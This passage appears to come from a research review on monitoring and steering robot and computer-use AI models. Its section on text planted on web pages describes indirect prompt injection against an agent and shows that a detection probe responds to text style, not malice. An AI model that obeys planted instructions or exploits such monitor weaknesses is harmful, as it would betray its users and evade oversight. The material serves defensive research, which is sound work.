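Even a correct false-alarm rate doesn't tell an operator how seriously to take an alarm, because that also depends on how often the robot fails. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}$$

In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, about 58% of runs failed. At that failure rate, a monitor that detects 35% of failures ($D=0.35$) and raises false alarms on 20% of successful runs ($F=0.20$) would be correct in about 71% of its alarms. If 5% of runs failed, only 8% of its alarms would be correct. The progress probe, with $D=0.64$ and $F=0.05$, would reach 40% at the same 5% failure rate. Most of these studies use data in which a large share of runs fail, so a smaller share of their monitors' alarms would be correct on a robot that usually succeeds.

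### Text planted on a web page

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places an instruction on a page to make a computer-use agent obey it instead of its user. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested whether a probe could detect the planted instruction before the agent acts.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 recorded web tasks from the Mind2Web dataset. At each step, the model received the recorded screenshot and earlier actions, so its choices didn't affect its later inputs. In one step of each task, the researchers added an instruction to do something other than the task, either in a banner on the screenshot, in the text description of the page's elements, or in the text that a tool returned.

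The probe was a logistic regression on activations from six depths, from the projection's output to the last layer. At each depth it used five vectors of 3,584 numbers:

- the vector at the end of the image
- the average of the visual tokens
- an average weighted by attention
- the vector at the first text token
- the vector at a randomly chosen text token

This makes 107,520 numbers per step. The researchers trained the probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20, with about 20 altered steps and 200 clean ones for each kind of injection.

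The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for banners and could detect 95% of them while flagging 0.5% of clean steps. Planted text was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.705 in page descriptions and 0.771 in tool results. To detect 95% of those injections, the probe would have had to flag at least three quarters of the clean steps.

Li, Fan and Zhuang tested the obvious interpretation, that the model's activations distinguish malicious instructions in an image from ordinary content. They put other banners on the same screenshots, with the same position, font and colours, and scored them with the same probe. The last column of the table gives the chance that a malicious banner scored higher than the other banner.

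| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | Malicious banner scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| The same characters, scrambled | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

Banners of scrambled, meaningless text set off the probe as strongly as attacks did. With 20 pairs the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647), but there is no sign that the probe could tell the two apart. It may have responded to the attacks' punctuation and mix of capital letters, which the scrambled banners kept. The probe did somewhat better with harmless commands, ranking the malicious banner higher in 18 of 20 pairs, so its score may partly reflect meaning. However, there were only five harmless commands, and they could differ from the attacks in other ways.

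Taken together, the results suggest that the probe detects dense text in the particular style of the attack banners. The control that the researchers originally planned would not have revealed this. It used banners with everyday notices, which differed from the attacks in colour and length. The probe hardly reacted to these, with an AUROC of 0.537 against clean steps, which looked like evidence that it responded only to attacks.

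For the planted text, the main control was a classifier that used no activations, only four numbers: the step's position in the task, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. Its AUROC was 1.000 for both kinds of text and 0.614 for banners. The perfect score is inevitable because adding text always makes the prompt longer, while the difference is zero for every clean step.

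This control shows that the test can be solved without reading the text, but not that the probe used length, since the probe never received the clean version for comparison and scored far below 1. A comparison with harmless text of roughly similar length is more informative about the probe. The chance that malicious text scored higher than harmless text was only 0.355 in page descriptions and 0.362 in tool results. On this evidence, the probe was not detecting malice in text.

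Consistent with this, a probe trained only on the two kinds of planted text scored 0.512 on banners, so it had not learned a general sign of injection. Shuffling the training labels lowered the AUROC for banners to 0.492, so the probe passed the usual shuffling check, but that check can't detect this kind of shortcut.

The researchers also trained separate probes on each of the five vectors, using all six depths together. For banners, the probes scored between 0.985 and 0.999 on the three vectors from image positions, 0.968 on the first text token, and 0.578 on the random text token. The high scores at the image positions are expected, because the banner is part of the image.

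The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed the injection. The labels record only whether an injection was present, and the model produced a valid action in just 0.5% of steps. The probe functions as an input monitor, even though it reads activations.

### Harmful requests

Karne and Balaji (2026) compared probes for detecting harmful intent in a user's request across language models, vision-language models and the robot models made from them. Harmful and harmless requests were harder to separate in the robot models. Robot training may therefore weaken a signal that a safety monitor depends on, and a developer who reuses a probe from the original language model would have to test it again after that training.

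Such probes need to be compared with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a request but ignores their order. If it separates the same requests equally well, the probe may be responding to vocabulary instead of intent. Lower separability also doesn't show that a robot model is more likely to carry out a harmful request, because a probe measures what can be read from the model's activations, not what the robot does.

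### What a monitor's position rules out

Suppose a company wants an alarm whenever its agent is about to approve an expense, and the monitor uses the output of a standard vision encoder. As in the earlier example with the Approve and Decline buttons, that output is the same whichever button the agent is told to click. If the same screenshots appear equally often with both instructions, the monitor's AUROC is exactly 0.5, and more training data won't improve it.

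The same monitor could still detect planted text, because the text is in the image. But it would give the same score whether the agent was about to obey the text or ignore it. If an agent obeyed 10 of 100 planted instructions, a monitor placed there that detected planted text perfectly would raise 100 alarms. That might be acceptable if the aim is to keep such pages away from the agent, but not if each alarm stops the agent's work.

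This limit follows from the architecture, so we don't need an experiment to show it. It applies to any monitor that reads vectors the instruction can't reach. These vectors include OpenVLA's visual tokens but not those of $\pi_{0.5}$.

A monitor at the output end of the model may receive the movement without the goal. If a robot reaches for the red block on the left, the movement is right when the instruction is to pick the red block and wrong when it is to pick the blue one. The movement can be identical in both cases, and a monitor that receives only the movement must then give both the same score. This limit is certain only for monitors of the finished movement. The action expert's activations can contain more information, and Grant and colleagues could often identify the task from them in $\pi_{0.5}$. It is still unknown whether a monitor that uses these activations could reliably recognise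 a wrong goal.

Tests on robots don't answer this question because they mostly group all kinds of failure together. Monitors that read the action end of the network, such as SAFE on $\pi_0$, clearly detect some failures, but dropping an object or getting stuck may be visible from the movement alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test the action expert, and Podolinsky and colleagues plan to add its layers to their data.

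Those data would allow a direct test of the argument from position. In Podolinsky and colleagues' largest set of runs, 37% of GR00T's 1,258 failures involved acting on the wrong object. A researcher could train the same detector on the encoder's output, on the backbone's text positions and on the action expert, then score each version separately on wrong-object failures and on drops. If the argument is right, the version trained on the encoder's output should do worst on wrong-object failures, particularly in scenes where the instruction could have named any of several objects on the table.

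## Where interventions change behaviour

Experiments on language models suggest that the place where a model holds a piece of information can be a poor guide to the best place to intervene. An engineer who finds the layer where an agent picks the wrong button will probably try to change that layer, but a change five layers earlier might prevent the choice, and a change five layers later might override it just as well.

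### Rewriting a fact at the wrong layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model knew and used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's MLP activations helped recover the answer after noise had hidden the subject. Then they used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in that answer's probability:

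$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the false answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores about 0.95.

Facts traced to a particular layer were not reliably easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and rewrite scores was slightly negative (−0.13). Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

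These figures overstate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

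Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. A successful edit, like those Basu and colleagues made in LLaVA, is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact at that layer.

### Repairing a comparison between two images

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) provides a closer test in VLMs. Each question shows a marked point in one picture and four labelled points in another, and the model has to choose the one that matches the marked point. Some pairs of pictures contain exact copies of abstract shapes, and others show one scene from two viewpoints. In the hardest questions, the model has to match the same part of two different objects, such as the ears of two cats. Qwen3-VL-8B encodes each picture separately, so it has to compare them in the backbone.

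The model failed in different ways on different tasks. With copied shapes, it answered 41% of questions correctly, while a probe on the position that produces the answer reached 64%. With different objects, the evidence was in the relevant visual tokens but had not reached that position. The probe did no better than the model, and a readout from those tokens scored 16 points higher than the probe.

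For the copied shapes, Zhang tried to improve accuracy by amplifying the answer that the probe had found, multiplying the activations along the probe's directions by two or four. In another test, Zhang removed the activations along those directions. Although the probe could read the answer there, neither intervention changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

Zhang then used only the copied shapes to look for attention heads that connect each option to the matching area of the first picture, and found 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B, across layers 1 to 24, and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first picture, while keeping the total attention on it the same, lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points on copied shapes and 32 on two views of a scene. The drop was only 2 points on different objects, the hardest questions, so the original model's answers to them hardly depended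 on these heads.

Yet training the heads greatly improved those answers. Zhang added small trainable adapters, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, to the heads' query and key weights and trained them on 2,000 questions about different objects. The table compares this with training other parts of the models (accuracy in per cent).

| Trained part | Qwen, different objects | InternVL, different objects | InternVL, copied shapes |
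|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 35.4 | 52.6 |
| Comparison heads | 71.2 | 60.5 | 36.6 |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7 | 58.4 | 47.4 |
| All layers, similar number of parameters | 79.2 | 72.8 | 49.2 |

Targeting the identified heads gained only two to four points more than targeting random heads in the same layers. Spreading a similar number of parameters over all layers worked better than either. The targeted repair lowered InternVL's accuracy on copied shapes by 16 points, probably because the same heads handle both kinds of comparison, but raised Qwen's from 41.4% to 55.1%. The study did not test the models' general abilities after training.

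The located heads still helped explain the improvement. Zhang copied their attention patterns from the models trained in all layers into the untrained ones. Over three training runs, this recovered 35–51% of the gain in Qwen and 21–30% in InternVL. But restoring the original patterns in the trained models removed at most 17% of the gain in Qwen and 5% in InternVL, so those models could also reach the answer without the new patterns. Most of the transplanted gain came from changes in the heads' inputs, with their weights unchanged, so training had improved an earlier computation whose result the heads passed on.

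### Neurons for "fast" and "slow"

Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to individual neurons in a robot policy's backbone. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

$f_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is for the current input, and $w_i$ is what that neuron adds to the residual stream. Applying the model's output map to $w_i$ shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. If these include several words related to speed, the researchers can add the neuron to a "fast" group. During a run, they hold $f_i$ at a fixed number for every neuron in the group. A neuron with a normal activity of 0.3 might be held at 10.

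The test used OpenVLA on the LIBERO Long tasks, with groups of 10 or 20 neurons and intervention strengths from 2 to 20. On average, the arm moved 27.7% farther with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups, and the largest difference was 148.5%. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from about −0.1 to 1.4, so the difference was negligible in some settings and large in others.

The paper also compares layers, using neurons associated with "up". The average displacement was 0.007 for early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers together. The larger effect in late layers may not mean that they control movement, because each condition used different neurons and some groups may have matched the word better. The paper also measures movement along the y-axis, whereas other LIBERO studies use z for height.

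The researchers used $\pi_0$-FAST, a version of $\pi_0$ that outputs movements as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. They fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations with varying heights and 120 with varying speeds, without labelling the variation. In ten runs per condition, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Random neurons also changed little, which suggests the words were a useful guide for choosing neurons.

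The speed result is weaker than the height result. For speed, the arm always carried out the unsteered movement while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done. The test therefore doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still finish its task.

### A probe that also corrects the policy

In Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a linear probe determines how much to change the activations. The probe averages all token positions at one backbone layer into a vector $x$ and estimates some feature of the behaviour, $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$. If the estimate exceeds an upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds

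$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

to every position. This is the smallest change that brings the estimate down to the limit. For example, if $W$ is $(3,4)$, the estimated lift is 15 cm and the limit is 10 cm, then $u$ is $(-0.6,-0.8)$. Adding it lowers the estimate by $3\times0.6+4\times0.8=5$ cm. If the estimate is already within the permitted range, the controller does nothing.

The team compared this with changing the prompt and with Häon and colleagues' neurons in $\pi_{0.5}$. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot did what the researchers preferred. The wine bottle task used 100 simulated runs per method, and the others used 50 runs each on a real arm.

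| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Prompt | Neurons | Probe and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Hold a mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The method added about 1% to the policy's running time. In the last two tasks, the unsteered robot chose each object about half the time, so steering did not have to overcome a strong preference. It may work less well when the instruction explicitly asks for the fork. Success also meant only that the robot handled the chosen object, not that it completed the blender or oven task.

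This success doesn't show where the agent makes its choice. The controller adds the same vector to image, instruction and other positions, so the result can't separate their roles. Layers are also hard to compare because activations grow with depth, which makes a change of fixed size relatively smaller in later layers. Buurmeijer and colleagues note that this may partly explain the weaker response they found there.

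A readout can also correctly measure how far a model is from a target and still push it the wrong way, as *ObserverBench* (2026) points out. If later layers ignore the activation that a probe reads, changing that activation will produce the desired probe reading without affecting the robot. Here the robot's behaviour did change, so the direction must have influenced it somewhat, but the direction might represent the side of the table where the banana usually lay instead of the banana itself.

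An earlier version of the study, presented at ICML, found that simple probes recovered information about actions well from $\pi_{0.5}$ but poorly from OpenVLA. The newer version found this information in both architectures. Results differed more between simulated and real data than between any architectures, so the type of model matters less for this kind of steering than the earlier results suggested.

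Training data may affect what steering can achieve. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports SAE features for general movements and for meanings, but also others that memorise particular demonstrations. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation. Larger datasets promoted more general features, as did "knowledge insulation", a method that stops the action expert's training signal from altering the backbone. Steering a memorised feature might replay part of one demonstration without producing a behaviour that transfers to other scenes.

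*DiMaS* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which steering learned from a single task partly reflects features of that task. Learning from several tasks gave a broader representation of the intended behaviour.

### Pushing the action expert toward success

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer the stage that produces the movement. They record the action expert's activations during successful and failed attempts, then look for directions that matter mainly in the successes. A matrix called a conceptor keeps directions with high variance and suppresses the rest. If activations vary by $\lambda$ along a direction, it keeps the fraction

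$$\mu=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha^{-2}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how selective it is. With $\alpha=1$, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 gives about 0.09.

The method combines a conceptor for successes with the complement of one for failures, which produces a single matrix $C$. At each step of the robot's run, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h'=(1-\beta)\,h+\beta\,C h$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the intervention leaves unchanged any direction that $C$ fully keeps, and shrinks any direction that $C$ removes to 90% of its size. It is therefore much gentler than replacing one run's activations with another's.

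Steering raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on the LIBERO Long tasks from 43% to 80%. Adding a single direction, the average difference between successes and failures, raised it only to 47%. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark with varied layouts and objects, steering raised GR00T N1.5's success rate from 59% to 75%. Steering with random directions lowered GR00T's success rate by about two points, which suggests that the choice of directions mattered.

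The LIBERO experiment used an early checkpoint because the fully trained policy rarely failed. The large gain may therefore show how well steering can compensate for incomplete training. The GR00T result is more informative about fully trained policies.

The choice of settings may also exaggerate some gains. According to the main text, the team chose settings on 15 training runs per task and tested them on 30 new runs. But the detailed results for MetaWorld, where success rose from 57% to 82%, list the best of nine settings for each task. If none of the nine had any effect and their errors were independent, choosing the best after 30 test runs would raise the average success rate by about 10 percentage points.

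The evidence for transfer between tasks also has a problem. The paper lists a 67-point gain for a task that already succeeded 80% of the time, which is impossible. The table may have the source and target tasks reversed.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the action expert is the main bottleneck, because the backbone already holds the information needed for success. But steering the expert could just as well be compensating for a poor representation from the backbone. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to apply the same kind of correction to the backbone and the expert, with equal tuning.

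### Adding or changing visual information

Changes to the visual input can give later stages better information. Luo and colleagues added a second vision encoder, DINOv3, which exchanges information through shared attention with the last 16 backbone layers, where the policy was least sensitive to losing visual tokens. Success rose from 69% to 83% on ten tasks in RLBench, another simulated benchmark, and from 74.2% to 91.7% on real robots.

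More than half of the RLBench gain came from one task, sweeping into a dustpan, where success rose from 15% to 95%. Better vision could explain the improvement on this difficult task, but its size makes the average gain a poor guide to the effect on other tasks.

The team also tested alternatives on four tasks, including the dustpan task. The original policy succeeded in 65.5% of runs. Combining the new features with the ordinary image input raised this to 73%, and adding them to the deep layers raised it to 88%. At first sight, visual information helps most where the original backbone uses it least.

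But the successful version also used the policy's own attention to discard image areas that seemed irrelevant. When the researchers used DINOv3's overall summary of the image for this instead, success fell back to 65.5%, so the deep connection gave no benefit without a suitable selection of image areas. The researchers also did not report connecting the encoder to early backbone layers in the same way, so the experiment can't show that depth itself made the difference.

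*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a lighter intervention on the visual side. Its method, which needs no labelled examples, trains an SAE on a frozen CLIP image encoder, amplifies the features already active for the current image and converts the change into a steering vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs made individual units in CLIP's visual representations correspond more clearly to single concepts, which could make such edits easier to understand.

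In a standard VLA, an edit of this kind could make red objects more prominent, but it couldn't by itself single out the object named in the instruction.

### Costs and side effects

| Changed part | Study | Preparation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual path | Luo and colleagues | 0.8-billion-parameter encoder; pretraining on over 400,000 robot trajectories | 69% → 83% task success |
| Backbone attention heads | Zhang | 2,000 labelled questions | 43% → 71% correct answers (Qwen) |
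| Backbone neurons | Häon and colleagues | choosing neurons by their associated words | 27.7% more movement for "fast" than "slow" |
| Whole backbone layer | Buurmeijer and colleagues | labelled runs to train a probe | 14% → 74% preferred mug grasps |
| Action expert | Miao and colleagues | 15 runs per task, including failures | 43% → 80% task success on LIBERO Long |

These studies have different goals, so we can't use their results to rank the stages. A more accurate vision encoder helps with many tasks but doesn't let an operator request a slower movement. Steering toward success may help a robot complete a task without controlling how it holds a mug. Buurmeijer and colleagues' method gives more direct control over such details because it targets a specified range and changes the activations only when the estimate falls outside it.

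Buurmeijer and colleagues found that simply clipping the commanded movement also worked well for keeping the height to which the arm lifted an object within limits, although the minimum height required a tuned safety margin. Drawing up to 100 possible movements and choosing the best kept the arm within the limits in fewer than 10% of runs and made the policy almost seven times as slow.

The side effects are less clear. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that task success stayed high when they limited the lift, but this result covers only one set of tasks. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" neurons may combine slow, careful movement with getting stuck. Training is harder to switch off than steering and can have wider effects, such as the loss on copied shapes in InternVL.

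### Changing a choice without finding it

Editing a stage of the model can completely control an action even when that stage doesn't make the choice. Suppose someone changes the vision encoder's output so that the Approve button looks like Decline and vice versa. An agent told to approve a request will now click Decline every time, but the encoder can't be choosing the button because it never receives the instruction. Similarly, clipping a robot's movement changes what the robot does after it has already chosen its target.

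Testing an edit under both instructions and both layouts would narrow down what it changes. The table shows which button the agent should click after each of three kinds of edit, when Approve starts on the left and Decline on the right.

| What the edit changes | Told to approve | Told to decline | Told to approve, buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buttons' apparent identities | Decline | Approve | Decline |
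| The chosen button, to Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| The movement, to the right | Decline | Decline | Approve |

All three edits look equally successful in the first test. The second test reveals the change in perception, and the third reveals the fixed movement. For the banana and fork, the equivalents of these two tests would be asking explicitly for the fork and swapping the objects' positions.

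An edit that passes all three tests would still not show when the model normally makes its choice. Replacing "approve" with "decline" at the instruction's tokens would pass even if the edit came before the backbone had compared the instruction with either button. Grant and colleagues' edits may have worked this way. An edit in a later layer could also pass by overriding a choice the model had already made. Patching between ordinary runs, as in the robot experiments with pairs of household objects, is better suited to finding when the model makes its choice.
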